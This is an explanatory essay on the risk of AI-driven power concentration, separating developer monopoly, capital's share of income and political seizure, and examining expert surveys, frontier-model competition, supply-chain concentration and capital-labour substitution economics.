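# AI monopoly and centralised control: judging the risk and making a fallback plan

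## What is feared, and what a fallback plan is for

Artificial intelligence could change who receives the world's income and who makes its decisions. Most adults live on their own wages or those of someone close to them, and the people who run companies and states depend on others to work, pay taxes, fight and obey. If machines took over most of these roles, a few companies, owners or officials might end up with most of the income and power, and little reason to consult anyone else. Researchers in economics and AI policy call this possibility AI-driven power concentration. A fallback plan is what a person, a group or a country prepares in case efforts to prevent it fail.

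### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. A system that could do any desk job at an accountancy firm, from trainee to senior partner, and any desk job at a newspaper would qualify, but a program that only fills in tax returns would not, however well it does so.

Labour-replacing AI means AI and robots that do most paid work better or more cheaply than people, so that most human work loses its market value. If a robot could mend boilers for a few pounds, a good plumber would be as skilled as before, but nobody would pay a living wage for that skill. AGI could exist for some time without this happening, because it might be unable to do physical work or might cost too much to run.

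Capital is everything productive besides human work, plus the financial claims on it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a barber shop, where the chair and scissors are capital and the barber's hours are labour. Data centres, factories and software are also capital, as are shares in the companies that own them.

The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If a barber shop earns $1,000 in a day after paying its suppliers, and pays $700 of that in wages, its capital share is 30%. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share in developed economies has historically ranged from 20 to 40%. It is an open question whether AI that replaces workers could push it towards 100%.

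Power is concentrated when a small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can check them. This happens on a small scale when one owner in a block of flats buys enough of them to outvote the rest, then sets the service charge, picks the auditor and rewrites the rules of the residents' meeting. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if AI enables one actor or a few to gain power, those actors use that power to disempower most people severely, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The block of flats doesn't meet this definition, in part because the outvoted owners can still sue, or sell up and leave.

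Power is unequal now, but far from fully concentrated. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Power stays spread out partly because large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Their leaders have to pay these people and convince them that the work is good or at least tolerable. Water mills and spinning machines each replaced one kind of labour, but AI could replace many kinds at once and remove the need to convince anyone.

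### Three claims that people run together

Talk of an "AI monopoly" tends to mix three claims:

- One developer gets ahead of the rest and keeps a lasting monopoly on the best AI.
- Owners of capital, whoever they are, take almost all income.
- A small group takes political control.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Imagine the same middling country with three different futures.

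In one future a single company sells AI that no rival can match. The government caps its prices, as governments do for water companies, and people go on working alongside the new tools. Wages remain the main source of income and elections take place on time. This monopoly has limited consequences. Trammell and Patel use carrots as an example. Two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, with very little effect on overall income inequality, because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Unlike concentrated carrot production, they note, highly concentrated ownership of capital in general would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power.

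In another future, twenty developers compete, and anyone with suitable hardware can run open-weight models (AI models whose makers publish the trained parameters) that are nearly as good as the best. No developer makes much profit, and AI is so cheap that employers stop hiring. Income goes to people who own land, power stations, factories and shares, and the plumber owns none of these. There is no monopoly, and parliament could still tax the owners if voters elected people who wanted to.

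In the last of these futures, several developers compete, most people have jobs, and capital's share of income is an ordinary 35%. A president takes personal command of automated police and armed drones and cancels the next election. This is possible without a monopoly or a collapse in wages because the machines obey orders that soldiers might have refused.

The claims may still come true together, each making the others more likely. According to 80,000 Hours, great wealth makes it easier to gain political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to amass wealth. Most people could also become less able to find out what is going on and to coordinate in their own interest. The experts 80,000 Hours spoke to disagree about which of these matters most. 80,000 Hours also notes that a few people who seized one government, even a very powerful one, would still be far from making all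 the important decisions in the world.

Separating these dangers matters for planning because a measure that helps against one may fail against another. Shares in a robot manufacturer might pay well in the country where wages collapse, but they would be worthless in the country with the drones if the president confiscated the shares. A state payment to every citizen would rescue the plumber in the first country, but in the second the president could stop it at any time. If the only problem is a monopolist, a price cap may be enough.

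### How the discussion arose

Worries about machines and wages are old. Rudolf Laine shaped much of the present discussion with an essay published under a pen name on 28 December 2024, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024). Laine argued that labour-replacing AI would make human work less important relative to the other inputs to production. This would weaken society's incentives to care about people, while those who already held power would become more effective and harder to dislodge. Many readers thought the essay was about money, and Laine added a note at the top to say that "capital" included factories and data centres.

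A reworked version appeared the following April in a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), which compared states that live on AI revenue with states that live on oil. In the same year, the research group Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups, which examined how a small group could seize a country using AI in place of human supporters. On 29 December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the essay with the barber's chair and the carrots, arguing that full automation would make inequality from accumulated wealth grow without the check that used to limit it. Introducing the essay, Patel said they saw no obvious solution and found it "weird how little thought has gone into what to do about it".

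A cruder version of the fear spread in Silicon Valley during 2025, when people there began to speak of a "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who had not secured wealth or position before AI made it impossible to move up. Kyle Chayka's column in The New Yorker described the phrase as partly an online joke and partly a sincere fear, and brought it to readers well beyond the technology industry. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, an analysis by a company that studies social media, tracked the phrase to August 2026. By then Senator Elizabeth Warren had used it to argue for a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centres, people shut out of the housing market had applied it to mortgages, and cryptocurrency promoters were offering their coins as the way out. Because the phrase is also used to sell coins, its spread is poor evidence of anything except perhaps how many people are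 anxious.

Some people who know the technology well share this fear. In a New York Times essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) reported that most of Sun's acquaintances in the AI industry expect the typical person to fare badly and have no idea what to do about it. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). These people see the work from inside, but they also move in a small circle, and some of them sell products that sound more valuable the more they can disrupt.

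### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic picture of opinion. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read what the others answered and why, and may then revise their own ratings. The study covered 24 risks from AI in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. It drew 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds.

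The experts rated severity only for risks they knew something about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Of the 24 risks, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" came fourth by average severity, just behind three that tied for first.

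| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

In a separate question, all the experts, whatever their field, named the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization ranked second, named by 23.5% of them, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

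The 18% is not the chance of an AI dictatorship by 2030, because the scale also counts a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. That is far less serious than lasting authoritarian rule, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not match. The heading also combines the claims that the imagined countries kept separate, so an expert thinking of a coup and one thinking of shareholders would have given their points to the same risk.

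The panel's makeup may also have skewed its estimates. Its members specialise in AI risks, some put themselves forward, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Earlier research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do. The experts also differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe from power centralization was, and history offers no base rate for one. The percentages are therefore rough. The panel's judgment that this risk belongs beside cyberattacks and weapons is more reliable, and is probably enough to justify taking the risk seriously.

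In the table, the experts estimate that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from AI races by more than half, but would lower the chance from power centralization only from 18% to 11%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that those who build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

### Prevention and fallback

Prevention lowers the chance of a bad outcome, while a fallback limits the harm if it happens anyway. Replacing old wiring helps prevent a house fire, while buying insurance and keeping copies of the family papers at a sister's house are fallbacks. For power concentration, prevention includes competition law and technical checks inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours thinks well of audits and internal security measures that would stop someone from secretly training an AI system to serve their own ends.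 Fallbacks include savings, shares, a right to live in another country, and a public fund that pays every citizen.

In principle, prevention deserves more effort than a fallback plan, because it would protect everybody. But few people are in a position to work on it. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working specifically on preventing AI-driven concentration of power. For now, it advises most others to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because clumsy attempts could backfire. It also warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that had become inconvenient. A household that cannot influence any of this can still decide how much to save.

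Many private fallbacks are hedges, meaning assets or arrangements that pay off in the outcome that would otherwise hurt their holder. These can weaken support for prevention, because someone whose pension depends on the profits of AI companies has a little less reason to support laws that would reduce those profits. A private hedge also protects only its holder. Some public measures avoid these problems by reducing the risk as well as providing a fallback. If a state buys stakes in AI companies early and holds them for its citizens, ownership is less concentrated from the start, and there is income to share out if people can no longer live on their wages.

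Nearly all fallbacks, like fire insurance, have to be in place before they are needed. Bargaining also has to happen early, while people still have leverage. Leverage is whatever people can withhold or do that makes the powerful take account of them, such as work, votes, taxes or force. For example, a strike has no effect if machines have already replaced the workers.

It is therefore best to start by judging the danger, claim by claim, because the odds determine how much present comfort is worth giving up. The next step is to work out what savings can cover, since a lifetime without pay requires a very different sum from two years without it. It makes sense to choose what to own only after that. Money may be of little use in some of these futures, so work, residence and access to AI need their own preparation. Property and residence rights depend on institutions that no household can defend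 alone, so people also need to act together while their work and votes still give them influence. Public arrangements come last in this order, although they matter most for many people. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth, and a plan that begins with savings would do little for them.

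## Judging whether a few developers could keep the lead

The claim that one developer will get ahead and stay there is easier to test than the other two, because developers release models on known dates and independent testers score them. A monopoly requires a lead that lasts. If one company has the best model in March and another has it in June, neither can charge what it likes. Testing the claim therefore means checking whether the leader improves its models faster than its rivals can catch up.

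Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI of their time, are competing for the lead. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google have the strongest public models.

### What could make a lead last

The most obvious barrier to newcomers is money. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok-4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI and the most expensive at the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. A newcomer who raises enough money for this year's run may need several times as much for next year's. Newcomers also need chips and electricity, and a richer leader could buy up most of the supply.

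AI that does AI research could create a much higher barrier for rivals. Until recently, a developer improved its models by employing researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI could do this work as well as people, a developer could add researchers by running more copies of its model. The copies would help to build a better model, whose copies would do better research, and the cycle would repeat. Researchers call the rapid progress that would result an intelligence explosion. The first company to reach this point would accelerate while its rivals still depended on people, so they might take years to close a lead of a few months.

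Nobody knows how strong this loop would be. Rivals could start loops of their own, and 80,000 Hours thinks the leader would keep a lasting advantage only if its rivals started far enough behind or its first burst of progress was large enough. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines reaching human level. In a conversation published by the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell compared research to an assembly line, which engineers can speed up, but only so much in five minutes, however many of them work on it.

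A company can also keep its best model to itself. Even if it does so for safety, its own researchers then have better tools than anyone else can buy, and rivals cannot learn from the model by querying it. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and warns that access to the best models could become very limited if capabilities grow more dangerous or competition weakens.

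Rules can shut newcomers out too, sometimes as a side effect. If a law required six months of outside testing before any release, a company with billions in revenue could wait, but a start-up with forty employees might run out of money. The testing may still be worth it. Leading developers can also seek barriers on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention filing patents on a huge scale, securing the best sites for power generation, and using temporary influence to shape national and international regulation. A government that controls which models companies may release could end up protecting the incumbents.

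### What wears a lead away

The large companies work on much the same problems and often make the same advances independently, and they can copy the ones they miss. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a graph of how its results improved with more computing time. As Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Selling access to a model reveals more, because competitors can collect its answers and train their own models on them.

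Followers also pay less. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. If chip prices stayed the same, matching a $480 million model would cost about $160 million a year later and $53 million the year after that. The cost of building a frontier model can therefore rise steeply while the cost of matching last year's falls.

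Open-weight models push prices down further, since any company with the hardware can run them and sell the service. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built revenue of more than $65 billion a year. They describe an industry fear that AI models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins.

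Prices for the most advanced models have been falling too. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens of output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls this considerably cheaper than the previous model. The lower price is some evidence of competition, but a monopolist whose costs fall may cut prices too.

How much protection a cheap follower gives depends on the task. A shop that uses AI to answer customers' emails can switch to last year's model with little loss, but a bank would be at a disadvantage using that model to defend its network against attackers who have this year's. A leader could therefore lose most of the market by volume and still hold a monopoly on tasks where a slightly better model decides who wins.

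### What a year's lead is worth

A follower who stays exactly one year behind may be a serious competitor or a hopeless one, depending on how much happens in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which output at time t is

E(t) = e^(t^n)

Here e is about 2.718, and n determines whether growth is steady or accelerating. The leader and the follower move along the same curve, but the leader is c years further on, so its output is e^((t+c)^n). Dividing the leader's output by the follower's gives the ratio between them:

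R(t) = e^((t+c)^n − t^n)

With n = 1, output grows by the same factor every year, so a one-year lead (c = 1) always gives an output ratio of e, about 2.7. With n = 2, the growth rate keeps rising, and the same lead gives a ratio of e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t + 1). That is e³ at t = 1, e⁵ at t = 2 and e⁷ at t = 3.

| Time | Follower's output (n = 2) | Leader's output (n = 2) | Ratio with n = 2 | Ratio with n = 1 |
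|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 2.7 |
| t = 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 | 2.7 |
| t = 3 | 8,103 | about 8.9 million | 1,097 | 2.7 |

The follower produces at t = 2 what the leader produced at t = 1. It never falls more than a year behind, yet the leader's share of their combined output rises from 95% at t = 1 to 99.9% at t = 3.

These speeds are far outside experience. Even with n = 1, output grows 2.7-fold in a year. In an economy growing by 3% a year, a one-year lead means only 3% more output. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

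The result also depends on the lag staying the same. If copying cuts it to three months by t = 3, the ratio is then 4.8 rather than 1,097. If growth slows rather than accelerates (n below 1), the ratio shrinks over time, and if both economies reach a ceiling, the follower eventually catches up. The formula also leaves out trade, which would pass some of the leader's gains to its trading partners. The model is useful mainly as a warning that news of a follower "still only a year behind", which is reassuring when growth is slow, may not be when growth is fast.

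### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In an essay he calls speculative, Davidson takes the idea to its extreme and asks whether one country could end up with more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

In Davidson's argument, AI and robots first take over both mental and physical work. A country can then use its output to build more machines, which add labour and so produce more output. Growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the largest economy grows fastest. Davidson uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and everyone else, trading as a single bloc, has 40%. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the bloc's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the ratio of the leader's output to the bloc's has risen from 1.5:1 to 6:1. When the leader's output has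 grown a hundredfold, the ratio is 51:1.

Four conditions have to hold:

- The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, or the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson reckons that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.
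- It must accept a loss in the short term. No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so cutting back trade would reduce its own output for a while. If output were doubling every year or faster, the loss might seem a small price.
- It must stop its technology from spreading.
- Its members must not fear becoming the next victims. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology, binding commitments or a strong central government might settle that fear.

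Davidson is least sure whether the leaders could keep their technology from spreading. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. He imagines workers in Germany following instructions from American AI to build robots with their existing machines, which would leave the robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid such deals, even though American companies would compete for them. He thinks the most likely attempt to limit the spread would be for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to shut out authoritarian states.

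A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, expects much less to leak. The commenter argues that once AI does all the research inside a data centre, no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies will be able to get in, so even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone. This is a fair point about research secrets, but it is less convincing about products, because a buyer can still take a robot apart.

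Davidson considers it unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible", that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and before that monopoly ended it would have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would need to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that each doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so the same growth would take nine years. He later added that an intelligence explosion might make much faster doubling plausible. The government would also have to let a private company acquire enough industry to equip an army.

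A monopoly could be immensely profitable well short of this. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world GDP, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human work, and that a similar fraction might one day pay for AI labour. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion a year. But the $50 trillion is what people earn now, and AI companies would collect a similar amount only if they could charge close to the wages of the people they replaced. A monopolist might be able to do that, but competing sellers would drive the price down towards the cost of running the machines. The savings would then go to customers or to the owners of whatever remained scarce, so capital's share of income could rise without any AI monopoly.

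### How concentrated each layer is

Developers depend on suppliers, who depend on suppliers of their own. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each layer of this chain was as of July 2026, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard tool of competition authorities. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. Four equal-sized firms score 2,500, and a monopolist scores 10,000. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The last column below shows 10,000 divided by the score, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

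| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
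| Use of frontier models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

When a source groups small firms together, Akimitsu leaves out their squared shares, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too low. TSMC's 90% share alone contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100, regardless of who holds the other 10%. There is no full index for the AI chips themselves, but one firm supplies about 86% of them, which would put the score at about 7,400 or more.

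Concentration is lowest among the AI models that people argue about most, and generally rises towards the equipment and raw materials. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives gallium a concentration score of 9,804. The cost of gallium hardly affects the price of a chip, so the danger is that China could stop selling it, as it did to the United States in 2024. Competition authorities can do little about a foreign state or a foreign monopolist.

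The chip supply chain therefore has a few points where a government, or a developer rich enough to reserve most of the supply, could hold everyone else back. This doesn't make any one AI developer a monopolist, since ASML and TSMC sell to companies that compete with one another. A household worried about AI monopoly would learn more from news of an exclusive chip contract than from a new ranking of chatbots.

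The reassuring score for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many developers' models and so attracts people who like to switch. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. In August, Cloutier and colleagues still referred to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", although they thought competition had begun to reach beyond it. Revenue is probably more concentrated than OpenRouter's figures suggest.

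Many companies compete, but nearly all of them answer to either the Chinese or the American government. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. When frontier models are counted by their developers' nationality, Akimitsu's index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models.

### Where the race stood in late 2026

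Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many standard tests into one scale, shows small gaps between the top models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with a score of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since moved to the top, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

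Neither leader is best at everything. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a test covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, but found it poor at software engineering.

Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a public proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models since 2024 had lagged by roughly two to six months at release, with no obvious trend. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months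 in cybersecurity, where a small advantage can matter a great deal. As the toy model illustrates, a steady lag is good news only while progress is steady.

China's developers have remained this close despite export controls on AI chips, which Davidson sees as an early step by the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries. They have kept up partly by copying. According to Davidson, the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1 copied American companies' training techniques and improved on them.

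Good methods can also partly make up for a lack of chips. On top of the threefold yearly saving from better training algorithms, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another threefold gain. Together these gains come to about ninefold a year, twice the yearly growth in raw computation. This makes the price of a single training run seem less prohibitive to a newcomer. But a developer with many chips can run more experiments and keep the results secret.

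All these comparisons use public models. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so the best open-weight model is probably more than three months behind the best model in existence, but outsiders cannot tell how far.

How close AI is to doing research by itself matters even more. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong later tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work, and neither met its standard for employees. Studying AI is a different job from building it, and companies' internal models may do better. Still, public models that fall short on these tasks are probably not ready to run a frontier developer's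 research alone.

On this evidence, nobody has a monopoly on frontier AI at the end of 2026. A few companies are nearly level, and cheaper followers are some months behind. The case for expecting a monopoly later rests almost entirely on automated research, and a lead gained that way would probably show up in public rankings only after it had formed. A lasting monopoly therefore seems less likely than continued rivalry, but it makes sense to prepare for one without waiting for proof.

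### Signs that a lead is hardening or dissolving

The thresholds in this table are rough because nobody has yet watched an AI monopoly form. Several signs moving in the same direction for a year would be stronger evidence than any single sign.

| What to watch | The lead is hardening if | The lead is dissolving if |
|---|---|---|
| First place in public tests | One developer leads in most fields for a year or more | First place changes hands every few weeks or months |
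| Open-weight lag | It grows well beyond six months, or stays the same while progress speeds up | It shrinks to a few weeks |
| Prices | The leader raises prices and customers have to stay | Customers switch easily and profit margins fall |
| Unreleased models | Companies use their best models internally for longer and longer before selling them | Outside users get them soon after staff do |
| AI research done by AI | One developer automates nearly all of it and then speeds up alone | Several developers reach that point within weeks of one another |
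| Chips and power | One developer or one government reserves most of the new supply | New suppliers appear and many developers can buy |
| Rules | Only the largest companies can afford to comply | Small developers can comply too, for instance through shared testing centres |

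## Judging whether owners of capital would take almost all income

Even if no developer keeps its lead, cheap AI could move income from workers to owners of capital. Whether almost all income would move depends on how machines and workers combine in production, and on who owns the machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues in detail that the owners would end up with nearly everything, and several economists have replied to it.

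### Why more capital has meant higher wages

A hammer makes a carpenter far more productive, but a third hammer hardly helps, because the carpenter has only two hands. If owners keep buying hammers, they have to compete for carpenters, so the return on a hammer falls and the carpenter's pay rises.

Trammell and Patel also imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases and sell water at high prices. Each owner gains by digging another. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by a larger factor than the quantity grows, so together they earn less than they did at the start, while everyone else gets cheap water.

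Capital and labour are gross complements if piling up capital lowers the capital share, as it does for the oasis owners, and gross substitutes if it raises the capital share. Economists often describe both cases with one formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight of capital in production, and r measures how easily one can replace the other. If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, the capital share is

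aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20% more equipment per worker. Capital and labour are complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. In the table, a = 0.35, L = 1 and capital grows a hundredfold.

| Capital | Capital share, r = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | Wage, r = −1 | Capital share, r = 0.5 (elasticity 2) | Wage, r = 0.5 |
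|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.65 | 35% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.39 | 63% | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.52 | 84% | 2.70 |

When the owners' capital grows a hundredfold, their total income falls from 0.35 to less than 0.01 if capital and labour are complements, but rises to about 14.5 if the two are substitutes. The wage rises in both cases and ends higher with substitutes, so workers whose share of income shrinks do not necessarily get poorer.

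Workers can get poorer if AI also changes the technology, which the table holds fixed. If AI takes over so many tasks that a jumps from 0.35 to 0.9, the wage falls from 0.65 to 0.10 with one unit of capital. With a hundred units and r = 0.5, it falls from 2.70 to 0.91, though a smaller rise in a, to 0.44, would have raised the wage slightly. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for competitive economies. The labour share that gives the highest wage depends on the amount of capital per worker. While labour's actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages even as it lowers the share.

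### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. This can widen income inequality indefinitely only if capital and labour are gross substitutes, which Piketty believed they had been for centuries. Trammell and Patel dispute this at length, because the more wrong he was about the past, the more will change if AI makes his assumption true.

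Much of the evidence counts against the view that owners of capital would take almost all income. Capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for centuries, which makes sense if production needs both capital and labour. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a newer estimate that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, close to the r = −1 columns above.

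Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job, it would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% better as from making the workers 1% better. Inventors' focus on labour therefore suggests that firms were short of it. If machines could already multiply without workers, better technology should also have kept speeding up growth, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady.

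Trammell and Patel say Piketty's main counterexample is mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital's share of income dipped even though capital was scarce relative to output. They reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and they cite Matthew Rognlie's finding that the pattern reverses once housing is left out and depreciation and prices are handled properly. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, rejects much of the rest of their essay but agrees with them on this point.

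### Whether capital's share could reach 100%

Robots that can do manual work end the shortage of manual workers. If robots can also mine ore, run power stations and build more robots, each new robot stays useful however many there are, and the share of income going to owners of capital rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel call this full automation, meaning that machines could make every product, or something close to it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, even at high wages, but their work would no longer be necessary for production.

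There is no past example to check this against. Trammell pointed out in an interview with Patel that nothing has yet been completely automated if suppliers' work is counted. On that measure, capital's share of income in American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50%.

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but thinks that for it to reach 100%, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task or capital must keep growing without limit. Owners will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because new chips soon make older ones obsolete. If depreciation is 30% a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to bring in at least 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist.

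In the formula, with r = 0.5, a = 0.35 and output measured per year, the return on an extra unit of capital falls as capital grows but never drops below a^(1/r) = 0.35², or about 12%.

| Return that owners need | Where capital stops growing | Capital share at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 33% a year | 1.2 | 37% |
| 20% a year | 8.6 | 61% |
| 8% a year | never | rises towards 100% |

But better machines would raise the 12% floor, perhaps by a lot. Trammell and Patel accept that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, but they expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%. If machines could double their own number in about a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, they would easily clear Albrecht's hurdle.

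Albrecht has a stronger case for doubting that they could clear it forever, since land or energy would run short at some point. But diminishing returns protect workers only if human work is the scarce input. Land and power stations have owners too, so if land became scarce, rents would rise and the income would go to landowners rather than to the people whose jobs the robots had taken.

### Whether some human work would stay scarce

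Jones and Tonetti believe human work could stay scarce for a long time. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. A machine can fully replace a worker in any one task, but no amount of one task makes up for too little of another. If every task except one could be done in unlimited quantities, the last one would still limit output, and whoever did it could charge a great deal.

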